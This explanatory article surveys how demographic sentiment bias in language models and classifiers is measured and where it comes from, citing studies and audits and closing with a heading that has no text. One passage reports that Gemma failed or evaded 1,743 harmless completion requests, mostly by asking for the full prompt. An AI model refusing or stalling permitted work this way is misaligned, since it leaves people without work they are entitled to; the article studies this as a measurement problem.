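# Sources of demographic sentiment bias in language models: training data, model or classifier

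## What demographic sentiment bias is and how it is measured

Demographic sentiment bias is a systematic difference in the emotional tone that a system assigns to, or produces in, texts about different nationalities, races, religions, genders, ages or cultures. The system may be a language model, which is trained to predict text, or a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative or gives it a score. Researchers usually test for the bias by changing one word in a sentence and comparing the scores.

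One widely used sentiment classifier gives the sentence "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive. When "Afghanistan" replaces "France", the probability drops to 0.08. Both figures come from *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the page where Hugging Face distributes the classifier. *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that people downloaded the classifier about 3.7 million times in one month.

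Two texts that are identical except for the demographic term form a counterfactual pair. Only the country name differs between the two film sentences, so it must cause the difference in score. The comparison does not show why the name has this effect, and the reason matters to anyone who wants to remove the effect.

### From training text to a score

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of general text, from which it learns which words tend to go together. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. For example, developers turned DistilBERT, a compact language model, into a sentiment classifier by fine-tuning it on film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. To make a chatbot, developers instead apply post-training, which uses example answers and rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant.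 To measure the tone of the text a chatbot writes, researchers pass that text to a separate classifier, which returns a number.

A gap between groups can arise at four places along the way: the data, the model, the classifier and the test sentence.

One possible source of the bias is the training data. If the pretraining text mentions Afghanistan mostly in reports of war, the name will often appear near negative words, and a model that learns from this pattern may treat the name itself as a sign of negative sentiment.

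The model and its training can also contribute to bias, because two models trained on the same text can learn different associations. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 273 papers, lists model size, the training objective and tokenisation (splitting text into pieces) among the influences on social bias besides the training text.

The classifier can also introduce bias. The one in the film example has only two labels, and neither is correct for a neutral sentence, so something other than sentiment determines the sentence's score. Its fine-tuning labels are also human judgements, which may be prejudiced or careless.

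Finally, the wording of a test sentence may be ordinary for one group and odd for another. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) suspect that sentences that say a person is White are odd in this way, because writers usually leave that unstated.

In the film example, the model and the classifier are parts of one program, so we have to choose where to divide them. Here, what DistilBERT learned in pretraining counts as part of the model, and what the sentiment labels and the final decision rule added counts as part of the classifier. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) divides the sources of bias differently, into the labels, the selection of samples, the representation of the data, and a fitting method that exaggerates patterns. That scheme describes a single supervised system, so it has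 no separate category for a classifier that scores another model's output.

Several causes can affect the same sentiment score. Their effects can add up or cancel out, so a gap of zero between demographic groups does not prove that the training data, the model and the classifier are all free of bias.

### The classifier as the system under study and as the instrument

Two quite different kinds of study go by the name of sentiment bias research.

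One design tests the classifier itself. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran the same 8,640 sentences through 219 systems entered in a competition for sentiment and emotion analysis. People wrote the sentences, so any gap in the scores came from the classifier, including whatever training data, word lists or pretrained components its builders had used. Language models are now often used as classifiers too. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 of them on 39 yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the writer of a text seems competent or aggressive. These are judgements of character rather than sentiment, but the design is the same.

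In the other kind of study a language model is on trial and the classifier is the measuring instrument. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, wrote this down compactly. For an opening text *x*, the language model produces a random continuation LM(*x*), and a classifier *f* turns the continuation into a score between 0 and 1:

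$$S(x) = f(\mathrm{LM}(x))$$

Any gap in *S* may come from LM, from *f* or from both. For example, *From Minds to Models* (2026) used a sentiment classifier to score 378 responses from three GPT models on a scale from −1 to +1. The mean was 0.60 in the European condition and 0.27 in the Middle Eastern one. If the responses name the group, and the classifier scores text lower for containing the words "Middle Eastern", as the film classifier does for "Afghanistan", some of that difference would appear even if the GPT models had written equally warm text about both groups.

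The same caution applies to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Gopher. It scored the sentiment of the model's text about races, religions, countries and occupations, found lower averages for certain groups, and concluded that the models inherit features of historical and contemporary discourse about those groups. That is plausible, but the scores alone do not establish it, because a classifier that rates equivalent text lower when it mentions certain groups could produce a similar pattern.

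### Sentiment and regard

Sentiment is the overall emotional tone of a text. According to Language Log's post, it should mean the tone the writer intended, not the public's opinion of whatever the text mentions. By that standard, a proposal to go out for barbecue expresses no hostility, even if many people dislike barbecue, but the DistilBERT classifier scored it as almost entirely negative.

A text can be cheerful overall and still insult someone. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced regard, which is how favourably a text presents a particular group, in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*. For example, they label "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for a member of some group, as positive in sentiment but negative in regard for XYZ. They label a sentence about XYZ, "known for his kindness", who "had died alone", as negative in sentiment but positive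 in regard, because the event is sad but the description of XYZ is flattering.

Regard resembles aspect-level sentiment analysis, which *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) describes as tying each feeling to its target. In "John dislikes the camera of iPhone 7", the target is the camera. But regard also covers social standing, which a sentence can convey without emotional words. Sheng and colleagues ran the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" through two popular sentiment tools, and both labeled it "neutral". They then compared regard and sentiment on text from language models, using human annotations as the reference.

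A sentiment gap is therefore different from a regard gap. A model that wrote equally upbeat stories about two groups, but always cast one of them as criminals, could show a regard gap without a sentiment gap.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

The oldest sentiment classifiers look up each word in a list, where "wonderful" has a high value and "dreadful" a low one, and combine the values. Simple counting misreads phrases such as "doesn't look good", as Poria and colleagues explain, so builders added rules for negation and emphasis. VADER, a common tool for social media text, uses such rules. A classifier whose list contains no demographic terms will give both texts in a counterfactual pair the same score, whatever groups they name. It can still misjudge longer texts if the list gives low values to words that one group uses harmlessly.

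A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can then score words that nobody labelled, including names and nationalities. In ConceptNet's 2017 tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a classifier trained only on lists of positive and negative words gave "My name is Emily" a score of 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" a score of −0.47.

A prompted classifier is a language model that receives a text together with a question about it. Kohankhaki and colleagues asked models whether the sentiment was negative, neutral or positive, and used whichever of those words appeared first in the reply as the label. If none appeared, they picked a label at random. The prompt affects how accurate the classifier is. Mistral-7B classified about 50% of one test set correctly when given only the question, and about 70% when nine worked examples came first. These models are small by current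 standards, but the point about prompts does not depend on their size.

Each sentiment tool has biases from how it was built, so some researchers use several. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of online posts about social groups, includes separate scores from VADER, from the dictionary-based TextBlob and from a neural network called Stanza, so that users can take disagreement between the tools into account.

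### Templates and pairs

Most test sentences come from templates such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", in which the researcher fills the slot with one demographic term after another. Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven templates, seven with emotional words and four without. They filled the slots with phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son", and with first names common among African Americans or European Americans. To compare the two racial groups, they averaged the scores over all twenty names in each, which keeps one unusual name from determining the result.

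For language models, the template is the start of a sentence, which the model completes. Sheng and colleagues used templates such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for".

Templates let researchers control what the test sentences say. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) argues that a gap on Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences must come from the model or the instrument, because the sentences do not differ in content between groups. This rules out the test sentences as the source of the gap, but not the training text, where the model may well have picked up the association. The survey also notes that such sentences are artificial, so a gap on them may not match the gap on text that people write.

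### Three measures

The simplest measure is the mean score difference over counterfactual pairs. With *n* pairs, and with *s* for the score,

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(x_i^{A}) - s(x_i^{B})\right]$$

where the two texts in pair *i* name groups A and B. Suppose four templates give group A the scores 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.65, and group B 0.60, 0.50, 0.42 and 0.48. The differences are 0.10, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.17, and their mean is 0.075 in favour of A.

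Four pairs could easily produce such a figure by chance. The usual check is a paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error. The result here is about 1.9, but with four pairs it would have to be about 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had 144 pairs per system for race and 1,584 for gender. They ran 438 such tests, so they divided the 5% threshold by 438 to avoid counting chance results as significant.

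The false positive rate gap counts mistakes instead of averaging scores. "Positive" is a confusing word here: it means that the classifier applied the label in question, and that label may be "negative". For group *g*, among *G* groups,

$$\mathrm{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{non-negative texts about } g \text{ that the classifier labels negative}}{\text{all non-negative texts about } g}$$

$$\mathrm{gap}_g = \mathrm{FPR}_g - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{h=1}^{G}\mathrm{FPR}_h$$

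Imagine 200 positive or neutral texts about each of three groups.

| Group | Wrongly labelled negative | False positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 200 | 15% | +5 points |
| B | 16 of 200 | 8% | −2 points |
| C | 14 of 200 | 7% | −3 points |

The average rate is 10%, and the gaps sum to zero by construction, so a group's gap depends on which other groups the researcher included. Kohankhaki and colleagues pair this measure with a corresponding one for negative or neutral texts wrongly labelled positive. A group with a high gap on the negative label and a low gap on the positive label fares worse on both measures. Unlike the mean score difference, this measure requires someone to decide the correct label for every text.

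Averages can hide a difference in spread, and error counts depend on where the classifier draws the line between labels. The Wasserstein-1 distance avoids both problems by comparing whole distributions of scores. For scores between 0 and 1,

$$W_1(P_A, P_B) = \int_0^1 \left|\,P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau)\,\right| d\tau$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of positive texts, averaged over all thresholds τ above which a text counts as positive. For two samples of equal size, it equals the average absolute difference between scores of the same rank. For example, if texts about group A score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and texts about group B score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, both means are 0.5, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.3.

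Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to continue the opening "My friend is a/an ___, and we..." 1,000 times each for "baker" and "accountant". The distance between the two distributions of sentiment scores was 0.13, which means that the shares of positive continuations differed by 13 percentage points on average across the possible thresholds for "positive". The continuations for "baker" were more positive, but this is visible only in the scores because the distance has no sign. Finite samples almost never give a distance of zero, even when the underlying distributions are the same, so a small value needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Huang and colleagues call a model fair when the distance stays below a chosen limit, and they developed a training method to reduce it.

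The distance between sentiment scores can be computed in two ways: between counterfactual versions of the same template, or between all texts about one group and the texts about every group together. The results can disagree. If texts about bakers score higher than the others in one template and lower in another, the pooled scores may match even though the scores differ within each template.

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and showed that most of the metrics in them differ only in what is scored, how the scores are compared, and what baseline they are compared with. Whether a result is a penalty for one group or a bonus for others depends on the baseline. In *From Minds to Models*, the Middle Eastern condition scored 0.33 below the European one but only 0.08 below the control condition, which scored 0.35. Most of the named groups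 scored above the control.

### When a gap is an error, and when it is a harm

Texts about two groups may differ in tone because they report different things. An accurate news archive will contain sadder articles about a country at war than about a country at peace, and a classifier should score the two sets differently. Researchers use counterfactual pairs to rule out this explanation.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a study of the neighbouring task of hate speech detection, illustrates how much the choice of test sentences can affect measured bias. The language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When the sentences were identical apart from the group, GLM's excess error rate for statements about Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 0.2 to 7.8.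 Of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people, 8 contained slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the test had such items only for some groups. A good part of the raw gap therefore came from differences between the test items.

Content does not always explain much of the gap in sentiment between demographic groups. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compared the emotional tone of language models under Black and White personas across 600 news headlines. If concern about racism or policing had produced the gap, the gap should have been concentrated in the 42 headlines on race, immigration and the police. The odds ratio between the personas, where 1 would mean no gap, was 0.61 on those headlines and 0.59 on the rest.

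Equal treatment is not always correct, even between otherwise identical sentences. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, and that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They separate questions of fact from questions of value and from mere associations, because a difference that is right in one case may be wrong in another. The film sentence is an easy case because no fact about Afghanistan makes a statement of where a crew worked negative. Gupta and colleagues adopt the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's definition of harmful bias as systematic error that comes from factors irrelevant to the task.

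*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes representational harm, where a text portrays someone negatively or stereotypically because of their identity, from allocational harm, where resources or opportunities are distributed inequitably. Researchers have often been vague about which they mean. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of work on bias in language technology, found that 32% of the papers it examined had no apparent normative motive.

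A language model that keeps writing bleaker stories about one nationality does representational harm even if no one uses the stories to make a decision. A sentiment score does allocational harm only if it feeds into a decision. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. A small gap in scores is enough to change who waits if the two calls are close together in the queue.

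## Reported gaps in how models treat demographic and cultural terms

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, included a rough measurement of how the sentiment of model-written text varied with race. It collected the words that appeared disproportionately often in text about each race and scored them from −100 to 100 using SentiWordNet, a word list. "Black" had the lowest sentiment in five of the seven models. The paper warns that these scores also reflect history, since a passage about slavery will contain negative words whatever its attitude to Black people.

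Two years later, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) used the same word list on a model with 530 billion parameters and no measures against bias. The model completed each opening, such as "The Black person would be described as", 800 times, and the researchers averaged the scores of all the words it wrote. Text about Black people had considerably more negative words and fewer positive ones than text about Asian or White people, and the scores for those two groups were similar.

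The word list is very unlikely to have created that whole gap, because the frequent adjectives that distinguished the groups included "lazy", "immoral" and "animalistic" for Black people and "fair", "virtuous" and "civilized" for White people. The size of the gap is less certain because the sentiment average covers the whole text. According to the paper, only the first sentence of a continuation usually described the person, and the rest was about unrelated events.

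Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, used more natural openings, taking 23,679 from Wikipedia articles, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able". They had the models GPT-2, BERT and CTRL complete them, with CTRL writing in three different styles. They then replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions and ideologies with "XYZ" before scoring the sentiment with VADER, so that any bias in VADER against those words could not affect the result.

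VADER rated 8.2% of the texts about African Americans as negative, against 7.5% for European Americans, 7.0% for Hispanic and Latino Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans. The spread was wider for religion and belief, from 3.9% for Buddhism to 10.4% for Islam and 13.2% for atheism. (Hinduism was lower still, but had only 12 openings.)

The openings come from articles about different people, so they are not counterfactual pairs. This matters when reading the benchmark's regard scores. In Wikipedia's own sentences, the share with negative regard was 13.8% for African Americans and 12.5% for European Americans. In GPT-2's text, the shares were 30.6% for African Americans and 30.3% for European Americans. Negative regard was much more common for both groups in GPT-2's text, but the racial gap was smaller than in Wikipedia's. The same is true of BERT and all three CTRL styles.

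### Arab and Western terms in Arabic sentences

More recent studies mostly drop the separate scoring tool and have the language model itself label sentences in which only a name changes.

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tests how language models treat Arab and Western entities in Arabic text. Its benchmark, CAMeL, contains 20,368 entities, such as names of people, dishes, drinks, clothes and cities, each belonging to either Arab or Western culture. It also contains sentences from Twitter with the original entity removed. The sentiment test uses the 250 sentences that refer to Arab culture, including one that translates as "The worst Arab author in my opinion is ___".

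Two native speakers labelled the contexts as positive, negative or neutral and agreed almost perfectly. They did not label the 11 contexts about places of worship. Of the rest, 99 were positive, 91 negative and 49 neutral. The researchers filled each context with 50 random Arab entities and 50 random Western ones, which produced about 12,000 sentences per culture.

Naous and colleagues used the language models under study as the classifiers. They fine-tuned the BERT-type models on 30,000 Arabic hotel reviews and gave the GPT-type models five labelled reviews as examples in the prompt. They then compared the models' errors on the two sets of sentences.

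Nearly all the models made more false negatives on sentences with Arab entities than on those with Western ones, but false positives showed no clear pattern. Overall F1 scores, which combine how often a classifier's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, barely differed between the cultures. An overall score can miss the gap in false negatives because it does not record the direction of the mistakes. For example, if a model mislabels 1,000 sentences in each of two equal-sized sets, its accuracy is the same for both, even if 600 of the errors in the Arab set and only 400 in the Western set are wrongly negative labels.

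Naous and colleagues conclude that the models falsely associate Arab entities with negative sentiment. This is probably right, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a false negative is normally a positive text that the classifier misses, and with three labels, the classifier may have labeled it "neutral" instead of "negative". Second, the contexts suit only one of the two cultures. A sentence about the worst Arab author is ordinary with an Arab name but false with a Western one, so the two versions differ in more than the name. The sentiment test could have avoided this problem by using CAMeL's other 378 contexts, which have no cultural reference and mostly have sentiment labels.

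Gaps were more visible on the same benchmark's other tasks. In named entity recognition, where a model has to find the names in a sentence, F1 was up to 20 points lower for Arab locations than for Western ones. GPT-type models used "poor" more often in stories about characters with Arab names, and introduced many of these characters as born into "a poor and modest family". These are gaps in recognition and stereotyping, not sentiment, though a story about poverty may well get a lower sentiment score.

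### Swapping countries and politicians

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, with 1.9 billion data points. The test covers 228 countries and territories, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies, using about 12,000 templates, three languages and four prompt styles. All 16 models tested are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya families and range from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

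GPT-5.1 wrote the templates and was instructed to make the rest of the sentence determine the correct label. For example, in "Observers described recent diplomatic engagements with X as strained and increasingly confrontational", the sentiment should be the same whichever country X is. Each entity type has a sentiment task and three others. For countries, the other three cover the credibility of an action, the seriousness of a legal breach and the urgency of a humanitarian situation.

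The score does not count changed labels. For a template *t* and an entity *e*, the researchers take the probability that the model gives to each label *l* and weight it by how favourable the label is (3 for positive, 2 for neutral, 1 for negative). They then compare the result with the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all entities in the same template:

$$s(e,t)=\sum_{l} w_l\,P(l\mid t,e), \qquad \delta(e,t)=\frac{s(e,t)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

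An entity's bias score is the average of δ over templates. Suppose a model gives the sentence above a 10% chance of being positive, 20% neutral and 70% negative when X is Denmark, so *s* is 1.4. When X is Syria, the chances are 0%, 10% and 90%, so *s* is 1.1. If *s* averages 1.3 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.1, Denmark scores +1 and Syria −2 on this sentence, even though the model classifies it as negative for both.

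The scores are easy to misread because they measure how consistently a model favours certain countries much more than how strongly it favours them. Dividing by σ gives every template the same spread, so a model that favours the same countries on every template gets large bias scores even if it favours them very slightly.

Averaged over tasks, Western industrialised countries scored +0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Sweden scored highest (+0.62), followed by Denmark, Norway and Switzerland. North Korea (−1.26), the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and Syria (−0.91) scored lowest. The models also made more mistakes about some of these places. North Korea's F1 score was 0.10 below the average for countries.

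Only about 46 million of the 1.9 billion data points concern sentiment towards countries, so it would be wrong to quote the headline country scores as a sentiment gap. On the sentiment task, most countries clustered around neutral, with a few outliers such as Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. The divide between rich and poor countries was sharpest on credibility and humanitarian urgency. The pattern changed on legal breaches, where the models rated the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom all harshly.

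The audit also compared its artificial sentences with real ones, and the two usually gave similar bias scores, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.98 in the full results. However, the real texts were about politicians, parties, companies and news sources, so the comparison did not cover countries, the part of the audit closest to nationality.

The same kinds of country scored higher whether a model was prompted in English, Chinese or Russian. Bias scores were larger in English (0.203 on average, ignoring sign) than in Chinese (0.085) or Russian (0.088). Chinese and Russian entities scored slightly lower in their own languages than in English.

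Two of the same researchers had earlier run a similar test on politicians alone. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news, 150 for each of the three sentiment labels. They had removed any sentences that would become absurd or ungrammatical with a different name. They then had seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and open-weight models, classify the sentiment towards the politician in six languages.

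They measured how much the labels varied with entropy. If a share *p* of the names gets label *l* in sentence *i*, and there are *m* sentences, then

$$H_i=-\sum_{l} p_{i,l}\log p_{i,l}, \qquad IC=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H_i$$

The inconsistency measure, IC, is zero if changing the name in a sentence never changes its sentiment label. A sentence labelled "neutral" for half the names and "negative" for the other half contributes one bit. All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models favoured left and centre politicians over right and far-right ones, more strongly in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

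Political allegiance is not a demographic trait, and a model's rating may reflect information about Donald Trump that is not in the sentence. As a control, the researchers replaced each politician with an invented name that suited the same gender, birth year and country. The political gap largely disappeared, but small demographic differences remained. Female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01, and the models rated Russian and non-Western names lower than others. A real person's actions cannot explain these differences, because the names were invented.

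The larger audit compared the full pattern of answers for every pair of politicians. The most similar pairs often shared a first name, such as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar. This may be because a model responds mainly to the name when it knows little about the person.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Both studies found more bias in larger models. In the audit, the average size of the bias score was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. Because the score standardises each sentence, this difference may only mean that larger models are biased more consistently rather than more strongly. The politician study averaged the sentiment labels without standardising each sentence, and Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B still showed wider political gaps than their smaller versions. Larger models are therefore probably more strongly biased, at least about politicians. Their labels also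 agreed more across languages.

The evidence on instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, is weaker. Elbouanani and colleagues report in the audit that it reduces bias from 0.432 in base models to 0.346 in tuned ones. The effect size is 0.086 standard deviations, which is negligible on the paper's own scale. The paper also gives the same two numbers for the variation between languages, with an effect size of 0.434, so one of the two results may be misreported. The charts do support a reduction for some pairs: the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B deviate further from neutral than the tuned versions. Tuning left the ranking of groups largely unchanged.

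### Stating a group and sounding like one

All the tests so far put the group into the text the model reads or writes about. A chatbot's tone may also depend on who is asking. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether it matters how the model learns who that is.

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B were asked to complete 2,219 openings from BOLD on gender, race, religion and politics, using one sentence for each. In the explicit condition, the user declared an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"; the alternatives to "Black" were "White" and "Singaporean". In the implicit condition, the user declared no identity but wrote the request in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard American English. The openings stayed the same throughout.

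Haq and Saldías scored the replies with Sheng and colleagues' regard classifier, which returns the probability that the regard is negative. They subtracted the original Wikipedia sentence's probability from each reply's. The table gives the difference from the White user's score in the same condition, in percentage points.

| User | Identity declared | Identity implied by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.5 | +0.6 |
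| Singaporean | −0.8 | +1.6 |

Compared with White users, users who said they were Black or Singaporean got slightly less negative text, while users who only implied this through dialect got slightly more negative text. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training changes how models respond to explicit identity words but not to dialect. They cite work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when a prompt named the race and unfavourably when only the dialect implied it.

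The differences in completion were much larger. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, including 630 times after a declaration that the user was Black. It failed 116 times when the request was in African American Vernacular English, 95 times when it was in standard English and 16 times when it was in Singlish. Qwen never refused. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In the rest, it mostly evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

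This complicates the regard result, because the researchers could score only the sentences Gemma wrote. If Gemma tended not to continue controversial openings, the remaining replies would look milder, especially for users who said they were Black. The paper acknowledges this problem. Each dialect condition also uses only one wording, which language models helped draft and no native speaker wrote, so the 1.6-point gap for "Singlish" was measured on a single Singlish sentence.

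### Agreement, conflict and reliance on one classifier

The most consistent finding is that models treat non-Western names and places less favourably than Western ones. It appears in tests using Arabic tweets, artificial news sentences in three languages, and invented politicians. The last two results come from some of the same researchers and models, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

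Results for race are harder to reconcile. The early word-list studies found clearly lower scores for text about Black people, but BOLD found a difference of less than one percentage point between Black people and European Americans. Haq and Saldías found a gap whose direction depended on how the user revealed their identity. Kohankhaki and colleagues found that negative labels were more common for texts that marked a person as White. Some of these results don't actually conflict, because some studies measured text about Black people and others measured replies to Black users. Still, the sentiment evidence is too mixed to summarize as "models are more negative about Black people."

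Which gender appears to be at a disadvantage can depend on the measure. In BOLD, VADER rated 6.9% of texts about men as negative and 4.7% of those about women, which is consistent with the higher scores for female politicians in both name-swapping studies. But the regard classifier rated texts about men as positive more often than texts about women, and it did so in the texts from every source, including Wikipedia.

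Average gaps are also far smaller than the gap in the film sentence about France and Afghanistan. Across thousands of sentences, the differences tend to be a few points or less, though they are much larger for a few terms such as North Korea. None of the studies covers the most capable current systems, and the newest models in the audit date from April 2025.

The studies also differ in how much they depend on one scoring tool.

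| Study | What produced the scores |
|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | One word list, SentiWordNet |
| *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* | One word list, SentiWordNet |
| Dhamala and colleagues | VADER for sentiment, one classifier for regard |
| Naous and colleagues | The tested models, after fine-tuning or with examples |
| Elbouanani and colleagues, politicians | The seven tested models |
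| Elbouanani and colleagues, entity audit | The 16 tested models |
| Haq and Saldías | One regard classifier |

The pattern in the three name-swapping studies recurs across many models, so it does not depend on any single classifier. But the model and the classifier are the same system, so these studies cannot separate a bias in one from a bias in the other.

Scores for model-written text depend heavily on the scoring tool. Dhamala and colleagues took the most care, masking names and checking VADER against crowd workers' ratings, though the workers rated only texts from the gender part of the benchmark. They also used the regard classifier only for race and gender, because its training examples covered few groups. Haq and Saldías applied the same classifier to text about religion and politics as well, and found identity gaps of 0.5 to 1.6 points. A classifier error of that size could remove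 the gap or reverse it. One Chinese-language study compared three classifiers, but the dialect result still comes from a single classifier.

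## The case that the training text is the source

The usual explanation for a sentiment gap is that the model picked it up from its training text. The argument goes as follows:

1. Text about some groups contains more negative words than text about other groups.
2. During pretraining, a language model learns which words tend to occur together.
3. The model therefore associates some groups with negative words, and this affects what it writes about them and how it classifies text that mentions them.

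Few researchers would dispute that language models learn which words occur together, because pretraining rewards it. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The war in Afghanistan killed thousands." One common procedure hides the word "war", has the model guess it, and adjusts the model's internal values to make "war" a more likely guess. After many such sentences, the model is more likely to predict words about violence when it sees "Afghanistan". Nothing in the procedure limits this effect to sentences about the war, so it may carry over to a sentence about where a crew shot a film.

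It is less obvious that text about some groups is more negative, or that models are biased against the same groups. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that researchers had widely assumed a link between pretraining data and bias but had no easy way to check it. Training corpora are enormous, and many developers don't publish them.

### How to audit a corpus

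To audit a corpus for sentiment, researchers list terms for each group, find every passage that contains one, score the surrounding text and average the scores by group. If the scoring tool is a list of positive and negative words, a simple summary for group *g* is the share of those words that are positive:

$$\text{positivity}_g=\frac{\text{positive words near } g}{\text{positive words near } g+\text{negative words near } g}$$

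If the paragraphs that mention a group contain 600 positive words and 400 negative ones, the group's positivity is 60%. Words not on the list have no effect.

Search terms can collect the wrong sentences before any scoring begins. "Black" is usually a color, so a search for the word alone collects sentences about shoes and cars. Even "he" can be ambiguous. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), which concerns gender associations and not sentiment, found that 66% of the distinct words in a large English corpus occur at least once with "he" and 44% with "she". Some of the difference may come from stray Spanish text, in which "he" is a form of the verb "to have".

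Like the word-list scores for GPT-3, an audit of this kind does not measure the writer's attitude. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that the writers were prejudiced, but it matters much less to the argument above, which depends only on the negative words being in the text.

### "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4

Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a corpus that Google used to train its language model T5. C4 contains 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) of English web text from April 2019. The researchers started with a model's bias and then looked for a matching pattern in the corpus.

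The model was UnifiedQA, a question-answering system built on T5. It answered 294,000 questions, each comparing two of 15 ethnicities. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman in the same class and asked which drove badly. Nothing in the text indicates the answer, so the choice depends on the model's associations. Each question had a twin that asked about a good quality instead. An ethnicity scored a point when the model picked it for the good quality or picked the other one for the bad quality. "Jewish" scored a point 67.1% of the time, the highest figure, and "Arab" 37.0% of the time, the second lowest after "African" at 36.6%. The test measures stereotype preference, and only loosely measures sentiment.

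Dodge and colleagues then collected every paragraph in C4 that contained "Jewish" or "Arab". They chose these words because both were near the extremes and easy to search for. To score the paragraphs, they combined word lists from many Reddit communities, removed overtly ethnic terms, and kept the 250 most positive and 250 most negative words. They repeated the count for two news sites within C4.

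| Text | Positivity near "Jewish" | Positivity near "Arab" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| *New York Times* | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 |
| Al Jazeera | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 |

The two groups rank in the same order in the corpus and in the model, as expected if the training text is the source. But with only two groups, the orders would agree half the time by chance. A count for all 15 ethnicities would have been a much stronger test.

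The size of the gap also depends on the word list. It fell to 2.0 points with the list from VADER and to 1.4 points with a small list made from the words in the test questions. The gap favored "Jewish" with all three lists, so its direction seems fairly reliable, but its size could be anything from slight to moderate.

The corpus gap of 7.5 points and the model's gap of 30 aren't comparable, so the difference between them doesn't show that the model amplified the bias. UnifiedQA had to choose one ethnicity each time, and a very slight preference could decide a question.

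Positivity differs far more between the news sites than between the two groups. Near "Jewish", it was 74.0% in the *New York Times* and 42.5% in Al Jazeera, presumably because the sites cover different events. The mix of sources in a corpus could therefore matter a lot. Al Jazeera showed no gap between the groups, but only about 1,600 of its scored words were near "Jewish", and a gap of two or three points could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

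Developers also shape the text by choosing what to discard. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages that discussed LGBTQ+ identities. Many of the discarded pages were pornographic or hateful, but others were about medicine or religion. A filter like this can make the remaining text about a group more positive or more negative on average.

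### Two audits that disagree about the sign

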